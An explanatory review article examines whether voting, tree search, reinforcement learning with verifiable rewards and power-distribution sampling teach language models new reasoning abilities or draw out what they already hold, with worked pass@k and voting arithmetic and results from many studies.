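# Do better sampling and reinforcement learning teach language models to reason, or draw out what they already know?

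## What counts as already known and what counts as learned

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Researchers have found several ways to get more correct answers to mathematics and programming problems from such a model. Two of them don't change the weights. Voting samples many answers and keeps the most common one, while tree search explores partial solutions and drops those that look unpromising. Other methods train the model further. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) repeatedly trains a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems, checks each attempt automatically,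 and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Distillation trains the model to reproduce a stronger model's solutions.

Scores can rise under all of these methods, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the methods mostly make existing abilities easier to reach, which is called elicitation, while others think at least some of the training adds abilities the model lacked. The answer matters in practice. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability may surface with very little data and computing power, possibly for people who have little of either, whereas an ability that training must teach presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

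If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before RLVR and 50% afterwards, anyone who asks it once will say it has learned something. But someone who was willing to run the old model 35 times and could recognise a correct answer already had about an even chance of getting one.

### How a model assigns probability to a solution

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z is the score and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The sampler draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the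 product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) write in *Inside-Out*.

Such products shrink so fast that even if every token of a 500-token solution had probability 0.99, the model would reproduce that exact text in fewer than 1% of attempts. But a problem usually has an enormous number of correct write-ups, and the model's success rate, such as the 2% in the example, is the sum of their probabilities.

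Most of those write-ups contain a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A verifier, such as an answer key, a program's unit tests, or a second model trained to give scores, then decides whether the attempt counts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards for the finished response from rewards for each reasoning step. Checking only the final answer takes little work, but it lets lucky guesses through. For example, flipping a coin gives a 99% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right at least once in seven attempts.

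The base model is the model before the training step under study, so which model counts as the base depends on the step. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the main base model was a small model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. What counts as already known in that study therefore includes what the model learned from a teacher's solutions as well as from pretraining.

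### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a problem has success rate p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 128, every attempt fails with probability 0.98^128, or about 0.075, so the old model finds a solution about 92% of the time. The retrained model, with p = 0.5, has a more than 99% chance of finding one within eight attempts. Its pass@1 is 25 times the old model's, but its pass@128 is only about 8% higher.

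This calculation needs the success rate on a single problem, not a benchmark average. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@128 is still 2%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, therefore calculate the curve for each problem and average the curves. This shows how training can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k, by pushing the success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others.

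In practice nobody knows p and researchers must estimate it. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy figure, and putting the observed share of correct samples into the formula above gives one that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

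pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. With 200 samples of which 4 are correct, the estimator puts pass@100 at 94%, against 87% from the simpler formula. Either figure can be off for a single problem, but the estimator's errors cancel out over many repetitions. It does require that the n samples be independent draws for the same prompt, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) singles out because some evaluations of code have counted test cases as if they were attempts.

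Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on k. For one of the smaller versions, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, since variety helps when only one success is needed. Pass@k also assumes an oracle that can pick out the correct sample, so a high score doesn't show that correct answers can be identified in practice. For a further-tuned version of Codex, using unit tests to choose among 100 samples solved 77.5% of problems, while choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

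### Three senses of "already there"

**Any nonzero probability.** On the most permissive reading, a base model already has a solution if it gives that solution any probability above zero. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token, and hence every finite text, a positive probability. Even a network with random weights passes this test. If it spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, it would produce a given 500-token proof with probability 10^−2500. On this reading, no training method could add a solution, because the base model already has them all. Samplers often cut off the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but this limit comes from the sampler's settings. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject nonzero probability as too weak a test and instead ask what a model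 can produce within a finite budget.

**Success within a stated number of attempts.** Wu and colleagues make the budget explicit. Let s(x) be the chance that one response to question x passes the verifier, with the temperature and any cut-off held fixed. The accessible questions at threshold ε are those for which the chance exceeds ε:

A_ε = { x : s(x) > ε }.

The value of ε is not determined mathematically. Sampling limits how small it can usefully be, because n attempts will rarely reveal a success rate far below 1/n. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.037%, which does not prove that the question is out of reach. The choice of ε matters in real data. On one set of dice puzzles, the base model in Wu and colleagues' experiments solved none within four attempts, 32% within 128, and all of them within 8,192. They had first rewritten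 the fractions in the answer key in the typesetting notation that the base model often used. Without such repairs, a format mismatch can be mistaken for a missing ability. Base models often catch up with their RLVR-trained versions in this way when k is large.

Whether the 2% example counts as learning depends on the threshold. Li and Liu would place it in the "tail", their word for behaviour that is rare in a single attempt but turns up under repeated sampling, and would call the rise to 50% elicitation. Wang and colleagues put any problem with a success rate under about 2.3% in a "null set" of problems the model cannot solve, and any problem at 12.5% or more in a "feasible set", so by their cutoffs the same rise is a new capability. The lower cutoff is hard to defend as a mark of inability. It comes from a rule for interpreting 128 straight failures, which cannot exclude a true rate as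 high as 2.3%. If a problem's success rate is known to be 2%, 128 attempts will usually solve it.

**Component skills present but never combined.** Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps succeed independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% raises the chain's success rate to about 17%. They conclude that RLVR can create the ability to solve whole problems by amplifying existing skill at individual steps, and they report that training on single steps did improve performance on longer chains. Even before training, about one in four batches of 128 attempts at the five-step problem would contain a success, so "never" is an exaggeration there. With ten steps, the starting chance is about six in a million, and "never" is fair for any ordinary number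 of attempts. The arithmetic also assumes that the model tries the right steps in the right order. If it doesn't, improving the steps alone won't supply the missing plan.

### Facts, skills and the habit of using a skill

Models also hold different kinds of knowledge, and sampling reveals some kinds more reliably than others. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed at its end. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in several wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out some reasoning. Across the models tested, such reasoning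 recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. In these cases the chain of thought served at least partly to retrieve stored facts.

Gekhman and colleagues found facts that sampling missed. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it in any sample. Repeated failure to produce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it. However, recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing one, and may be little help on a problem that needs a long derivation.

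A skill is a procedure, such as checking an intermediate result or backing out of a dead end. A model can have a skill but seldom use it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested for this by building hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and a classifier reading the trained model's activations decided when to steer it towards one of a handful of reasoning behaviours. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for distilled ones. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use a skill. The test doesn't fully separate having a skill from using it at the right time, because the hybrid relies on the trained model's activations as it writes and the researchers fitted the steering to that model's output.

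### What each method receives from outside

Another approach is to ask what information a method adds. If it adds none from outside the model, any gain must come from what the weights already contain.

| Method | Information from outside the model | Who writes the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | None | The model |
| Tree search | None if the model rates its own steps; otherwise the judgements of a separate scorer | The model |
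| STaR | Answer keys for the training problems | The model |
| RLVR | A check of each attempt against an answer key, unit tests or another program | The model |
| Distillation | Full solutions | A stronger model |

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. On a problem the model solves 2% of the time, it carries about 0.14 bits on average, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also says that rewards in RLVR are often less noisy than human preferences, but that positive ones may be rare. A written solution of several hundred tokens can carry far more information than a verdict, including steps that the model would hardly ever have taken by itself.

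A small amount of information can still change behaviour a great deal. Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much generalisable information ends up in the weights when a model trains on labelled examples. They add up the model's prediction loss on each example the first time it appears in training, then subtract the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. They also show why a few examples may be enough to change behaviour. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model that can already add might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can settle which kind of reply the task requires. Before training, a latent ability can be indistinguishable from an absent one, and the quick early gains from learning an answer format can look like a new ability.

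Li and Liu observe that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written example solutions, works the same way whether a person, a stronger model or the model itself wrote them, so the training objective does not show where the solutions came from. An experiment that compares RLVR with fine-tuning on weak examples therefore changes both the algorithm and the information, and cannot show which one made the difference.

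## Voting over many samples and searching a tree of steps

Voting and tree search don't change a model's weights, so any accuracy they add must come from the model's own distribution over solutions, from extra computation, or from whatever judges the solutions. The methods differ in how much they rely on each.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting over chains of thought and called it self-consistency. They put a few worked examples in the prompt (eight for arithmetic) so that the model would write out its reasoning, and sampled 40 responses to each question independently. From each response they took the final answer, which for arithmetic was the first number after the words "The answer is", and discarded the reasoning. Then they counted. If a_i is the answer in response i, the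 method returns

argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a],

which is the answer a with the most votes. The term 1[a_i = a] equals 1 when response i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

The baseline was greedy decoding, which produces a single response by taking the most likely token at every step. That response may not end in the answer the model gives most often when sampled. Suppose one chain of thought has probability 20% and ends in 12, while eight others have probability 10% each and all end in 15. Greedy decoding may well follow the first and answer 12, although the model answers 15 in 80% of samples. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that lead to it, and a vote over many samples estimates which answer has the largest sum.

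Voting produced large gains in 2022. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. PaLM's score on the commonsense questions of StrategyQA rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Weaker models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to only 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting can only return an answer that appears in the samples, and on a task that asks for the last letters of four words joined together, UL2 scored 0.0% with both greedy decoding and voting.

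Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, slightly below its score with unweighted votes. PaLM assigned about equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the weighting did not improve the vote.

### Voting on the models of 2025 and 2026

Voting still helps newer reasoning models when the problems are hard enough. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared single attempts with votes over 512 attempts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, voting raised accuracy from 91.8% to 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 78.9% to 92.9% on the harder HMMT. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 68% to 82% on the AIME, which required 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million extra tokens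 in all.

Voting can add little when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that taking 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but used about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, and it probably is for everyday use, although it eliminated most of the remaining errors. The study is weak evidence about voting itself, because the difference is at most eight problems and a second model chose the most consistent answer, whereas the original method counts how often each answer appears.

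Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether long reasoning makes them more alike, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Whether wrong answers match matters on problems where fewer than half of the samples are right, and the share of such problems fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors with reasoning on or off.

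### When more votes help and when they hurt

Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question, one in 40% of samples and the others in 30% each. As the number of samples grows, voting converges on the most common answer, whether or not it is right. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random, first when the 40% answer is correct and then when one of the 30% answers is. It also gives pass@k for the second case.

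| Samples | Vote, right answer at 40% | Vote, right answer at 30% | Pass@k, right answer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 29% | 66% |
| 40 | 66% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 92% | 4% | over 99.9% |

With 200 samples in the second case, the right answer almost certainly appears dozens of times, but it almost certainly loses the vote.

The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) supplies a guarantee: its proof shows that a vote over K independent samples returns the commonest of m possible answers with probability at least

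1 − (m − 1) exp(−Kγ²/2),

where γ is the gap. With three answers and a gap of 0.1, the bound reaches 98.6% at 1,000 samples. A rougher estimate in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) puts the number of samples needed for 95% confidence at up to 4/γ², or 400 here. Halving the gap quadruples the bill.

Single-attempt accuracy alone doesn't determine whether voting helps. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with three or more options, it also matters how the errors are divided among the wrong answers. If the right answer is sampled 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, the vote converges on the wrong answer, but if two wrong answers split that 60% evenly, it converges on the right one. Voting can also help with a few samples and hurt with many. If the right answer has 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest is scattered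 over answers that hardly ever repeat, three votes raise accuracy to 31.5%, because the scattered answers rarely get two votes. As more samples are added, accuracy falls towards zero.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise when most questions lose accuracy because the gains can be much larger than the losses. A question the model gets right in 5% of samples can lose only five percentage points when the vote settles on a wrong answer, while one it gets right in 45% can gain 55 if the right answer is the most common. Both models are small and neither was trained for long reasoning, so the exact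 percentages may not hold for current systems.

### Coverage and selection

Pass@k measures what researchers call coverage. A system that must return one answer also needs selection, a way to pick the right attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a sample of 128 problems from MATH, the larger set behind MATH-500, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The paper tested three selection methods: majority voting, a trained scoring model, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the best accuracy from any of them rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

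When a program can check each attempt, it can also pick out the correct ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% in 250. An issue counted as fixed if any attempt passed the repository's own tests. Five attempts by this model also solved more issues than one by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. But on 11.3% of the issues, the tests could pass a fix on one run and fail it on another.

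Brown and colleagues found that many coverage curves follow an exponentiated power law,

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants fitted to each model and task. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance of total failure falls much faster than this, as (1 − p)^k. The slow curve comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. The easy ones drop out early, and later attempts count only on problems that the model hardly ever solves. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Here α describes how many problems sit near zero. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

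High coverage can overstate what a model knows, since a mathematics problem counts as solved whenever the final number is right. The tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and lucky guesses probably account for a good part of that. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chains of thought that reached the right answer on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them sound. Of the 15 chains from problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 were correct, one was faulty, and three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. They did not do the same check for Pythia. Programs are harder to guess, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in pretraining, in which case repeated sampling failed because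 the models lacked the knowledge.

The selection curve goes flat because a vote can never do better than the share of problems whose most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They estimate that votes settle within a few dozen samples. That fits most problems, but when the top answers are almost equally common, as in the table, it takes hundreds. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), with three models, voting over 16 responses gave the right answer 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses 43% of the time. In the other 57% of those cases, no method of choosing among the responses could have helped.

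A model's confidence sometimes provides usable information about which solution is right, beyond what a count of the votes shows, but it isn't dependable. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain count. Fu and colleagues also gained almost nothing from weighting, but they gained a good deal from filtering. They scored each chain by how sharply the model's next-token probabilities peaked over its last 2,048 tokens, kept the top 10% and let those vote. This raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on the AIME, and a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT by four points. Althoubi drew only eight samples per problem, too few for a filter that keeps one in ten.

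Voting therefore uses only the model's own distribution, and the extra computation goes into measuring it. Voting sharpens the distribution over final answers until nearly all the probability is on the most common one. Closely related methods sample from a sharpened distribution over whole solutions.

### Tree of Thoughts

Voting happens after every solution is finished, whereas tree search judges partial solutions and spends computation on the promising ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to judge them. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each step is an equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result.

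1. **Propose.** GPT-4 lists possible next equations for the numbers that remain. From 4, 9, 10 and 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. **Score.** GPT-4 rates each new position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to bring to 24. It does this three times per position.
3. **Keep.** The program keeps the five best positions and drops the rest.
4. **Repeat.** After three rounds each surviving path has one number left, and GPT-4 writes out the best path as a single equation. Here 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 complete the solution.

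This version is a breadth-first search, which advances all the surviving paths together and never returns to a position it has dropped. For 5×5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search. It fills in the most promising word, then checks whether every remaining clue still has a possible answer that fits the letters in place. If any clue doesn't, the program backtracks to the previous position and tries the next candidate.

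On 100 fairly hard games of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 9% with a vote over 100 chains. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one position per round and 74% when it kept five. A stronger baseline, which counts a game as solved if any of 100 independent chains is right, reached 49%. This is a reasonable comparison because anyone can check the arithmetic. The 100 chains used about 6,700 generated tokens per game and the tree search about 5,500, so tree search did clearly better with roughly equal computation. It cost more, at $0.74 a game against $0.47, but spending the difference on about 57 more chains would be unlikely to close the 25-point gap.

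The search's advantage comes fairly clearly from discarding most unwinnable openings at once. About 60% of single chains began with an equation that made the game unwinnable, then used the rest of their tokens continuing from it. To find out whether proposing steps or judging them mattered more, Yao and colleagues swapped in the weaker GPT-3.5 for each role. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the search solved 19% of games. Upgrading only the judge to GPT-4 raised this to 31%, and upgrading only the proposer raised it to 64%. Performance therefore depended mostly on what the model could propose, and a mediocre judge was enough to guide the search.

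On crosswords, the search solved 4 of 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, against 20% of the words for a version without backtracking. It sometimes abandoned a correct position because GPT-4 didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", and judged the position impossible. With this pruning switched off, the search reached the full solution of three puzzles that the normal version couldn't solve within 100 steps, although it did worse on average.

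Tree of Thoughts receives no answer key during the search, but the researchers helped it by deciding what counts as a step, how many positions to keep and how the model should rate them. Dividing the problem into steps this way suits the Game of 24 very well. On 100 GSM8K problems, which have no such obvious division, a simple form of the method scored 90%, compared with 86% for a single chain of thought.

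### Branching on the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, searched a much smaller tree that branches only at the first token. They gave pretrained models a question followed by "A:", with no worked examples and no request to reason. Greedy decoding usually gives an answer immediately. They instead took the ten most likely first tokens and continued greedily from each.

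In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the model must find the price of 16 glasses. Greedy decoding on PaLM-2 Large gave $60, as did several of the alternatives. The path from the tenth-ranked first token began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct $64. To pick out such paths automatically, Wang and Zhou averaged the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens across all positions in the final answer. This margin was 0.994 for the $64 answer and below 0.06 for the direct answers in their example. In 88 of the 100 GSM8K questions they checked by hand, the path with the largest margin contained step-by-step reasoning.

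On the whole test set, this chain-of-thought decoding scored 63.2%, against 34.8% for greedy decoding. A version of PaLM-2 Large that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 67.8%. Voting over ten ordinary samples from the same bare prompt scored only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples started with a direct answer, so few contained reasoning that voting could select.

This is one of the clearest cases of elicitation in the field, because accuracy nearly doubles without new weights, worked examples or an outside scorer. Part of the gain comes from added computation, since the reasoning paths are longer and each written step feeds into the next, but those paths were already in the model's output distribution. Wang and Zhou found fewer such paths on complex artificial tasks, where they think worked examples in the prompt play a teaching role.

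### Search guided by a trained scorer

The judge can also be a separately trained model. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. Either can guide a beam search, which extends every surviving path in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps the best. These models are trained on labels from answer keys or judgements of individual steps, so the search can benefit from information that the generating model never had, even though that model's weights stay fixed.

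Scoring errors compound over the rounds of a search. If each of ten rounds has a 10% chance of discarding every path that could still succeed, the search keeps a viable path to the end only 35% of the time. If the chance is 1% per round, it does so 90% of the time.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared tree search with re-ranking, which scores complete solutions and returns the best one, on database queries and GSM8K problems. They simulated scorers of varying accuracy by taking the true score and inverting it at random with a set probability. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time, and better at around 90%. Real scorers were often less accurate than that. GPT-4-Turbo ranked correct programs above wrong ones in 93.8% of pairs on GSM8K but only about 76% on the two database benchmarks,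 and the open CodeLlama-13B managed 62% at best without extra training. With real scorers, tree search took 10 to 20 times as long for negligible gains. GPT-4's middling judgements were good enough for the Game of 24, probably because that search is only three steps deep and keeps five positions at a time.

More computation can make the problem worse. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points with a single solution but had lost its lead by 16 solutions. On MATH, search guided by an outcome value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. They traced 77–89% of the failures under the outcome value models to a round in which the scoring eliminated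 every path that could have worked.

The comparison favors search in one respect, because the beam tried eight candidate steps for every path it kept and so used far more computation per finished solution. But it also favors repeated sampling, because it measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. A system that has to give one answer without an answer key may still do better with a single path guided by a scorer.

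Some of the decline comes from how a search allocates its tokens. Monte Carlo tree search completes partial solutions, scores the results and uses the scores to decide where to search next. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, the accuracy of a version modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero levelled off and then fell as its token budget grew. Accuracy kept rising under a different allocation rule, which added random noise when sampling the first steps and eliminated half of the candidates after each round.

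An unfair baseline can also make search look better than it is. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a re-test of a method in which one model proposes useful concepts and another uses them to answer. The method's advantage over repeated sampling largely disappeared once the plain sampler was also allowed to explore. Studies still measure the resources used in different units, such as finished solutions, tree nodes, tokens, seconds or dollars, and the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls for a standard way to report them. The evidence so far suggests that search beats plain sampling with equal resources when early mistakes are common, prevent a correct answer and are easy to spot, a combination that ordinary word problems mostly lack.

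### Can fixed weights yield something new?

None of these methods changes the weights, so none of them can give a model new stored facts, though the same may not be true of other kinds of knowledge. The output depends on the weights, the prompt, the random draws and any outside scorer, and random draws carry no information about the world. If a model has never encountered a person's year of birth, voting can supply it only by a lucky guess, which nothing inside the model can confirm.

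Results that follow from stored facts may not themselves be stored. Wang and Zhou asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Greedy decoding produced "odd", while another path first recalled 1964 and then concluded "even". The year must have been in the weights, but the parity need not have been, since it follows from the year in one short step. Similarly, GPT-4 presumably didn't hold solutions to most of those hard games of 24, or it would have solved more than 4% of them in one go. It held arithmetic and some sense of which positions looked hopeful. Yao and colleagues quote the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in 1959 described problem solving as exploration that "discloses, in turn, more information". Here, dropping a bad position gives the search information that no single weight or memorised text records.

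Plain sampling could have produced the same solution, so it was in the model's distribution all along, but finding it that way could take an unrealistic number of attempts. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right in 10% of tries, a complete attempt succeeds about once in ten billion. With a perfect judge of single steps and up to 50 tries at each, the model finishes the proof about 95% of the time, using at most 500 tries in all. If "already known" means solvable within a realistic number of attempts, this search has made a previously unknown proof known without changing the model's weights.

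How much credit the model deserves depends on what judges the steps. If the model itself can recognise a good step, the search has used its existing abilities to produce a new result. If a trained scorer or a proof checker recognises the good steps, some of the necessary information came from outside, and the model could not have reached the result alone. Either way, the result lasts only as long as the text that contains it, and the model has to repeat the search when asked again, unless someone trains it on the solutions that the search found or on the answers that won the vote.

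## Sampling the base model's most likely solutions without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, making its likely solutions more likely and its unlikely ones rarer, then a sampler that does the same sharpening should match the trained model without changing any weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a sampler that uses only the probabilities the base model assigns to its own text. The sampler has no answer key, training problems or outside scorer, so any gains must come from the base model and extra computation.

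### The power distribution

If p(x) is the probability that the base model assigns to a complete solution x, the power distribution is

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible solutions y and α is greater than 1. If one solution is twice as likely as another under the base model, α = 4 makes it 16 times as likely. As α grows, nearly all the probability moves to the single most likely solution.

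Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but does so one token at a time and renormalises after each, which gives a different result. Karan and Du's example, taken here with α = 2, has four possible two-token texts, with weights of 0.40 for ab, 0.25 for ba, 0.25 for bb and zero for aa. (The weights add to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.)

- The power distribution squares the weight of each whole text. The texts starting with a get 0.40² = 0.16 and those starting with b get 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so the first token is a 56% of the time.
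- Low temperature squares the total weight behind each first token. That gives 0.16 for a and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 for b, so the first token is b 61% of the time.

Ordinary sampling produces the most likely text, ab, 44% of the time. The power distribution raises this to 56%, but low temperature lowers it to 39%. Low temperature makes ab rarer because it favors the likelier first token, b, even though the two texts that start with b are each less likely than ab.

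Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give an example closer to reasoning. A model that has to add 2 and 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer in 95% of cases and guessing in 55%. Ordinary sampling is then right 71% of the time, a temperature of 0.25 raises this to 74%, and the power distribution with α = 4 raises it to 86%. Ji and colleagues prove that the two kinds of sharpening differ by one factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token v is proportional to

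p(v)^α · ζ(v),

where ζ(v) is the sum, over every way of finishing the text after v, of the probability of that ending raised to the power α. The factor is large for tokens that lead to a few very likely endings. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because the number of endings grows exponentially with their length.

The definition doesn't refer to correctness, and sharpening solutions is different from sharpening answers. In the earlier example, one chain of thought with probability 20% ends in 12, and eight others with probability 10% each end in 15. With α = 4, the first chain gets a weight of 0.0016 and the other eight get a combined weight of 0.0008. The sharpened model therefore answers 12 two thirds of the time, although the original model answered 15 in 80% of samples.

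### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Karan and Du approximately sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from one text and repeatedly proposes revisions to it. The algorithm uses only the ratio between the target probabilities of two texts, so the sum that nobody can compute cancels out. Their version builds the solution in blocks of 192 tokens, with α = 4.

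1. **Extend.** The model writes the next block at a temperature of 1/α, or 0.25.
2. **Cut.** The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, with every position equally likely.
3. **Rewrite.** The model writes a new version from the cut to the end of the current block.
4. **Accept or reject.** The new text x′ replaces the old text x with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}. Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and the q terms correct for the proposals' own bias towards some texts.
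5. **Repeat.** After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the sampler moves on to the next block. It stops when the solution ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

With enough rounds, the results follow the power distribution exactly. Ten rounds per block may be far too few for an exact match, but Karan and Du saw accuracy level off at about ten.

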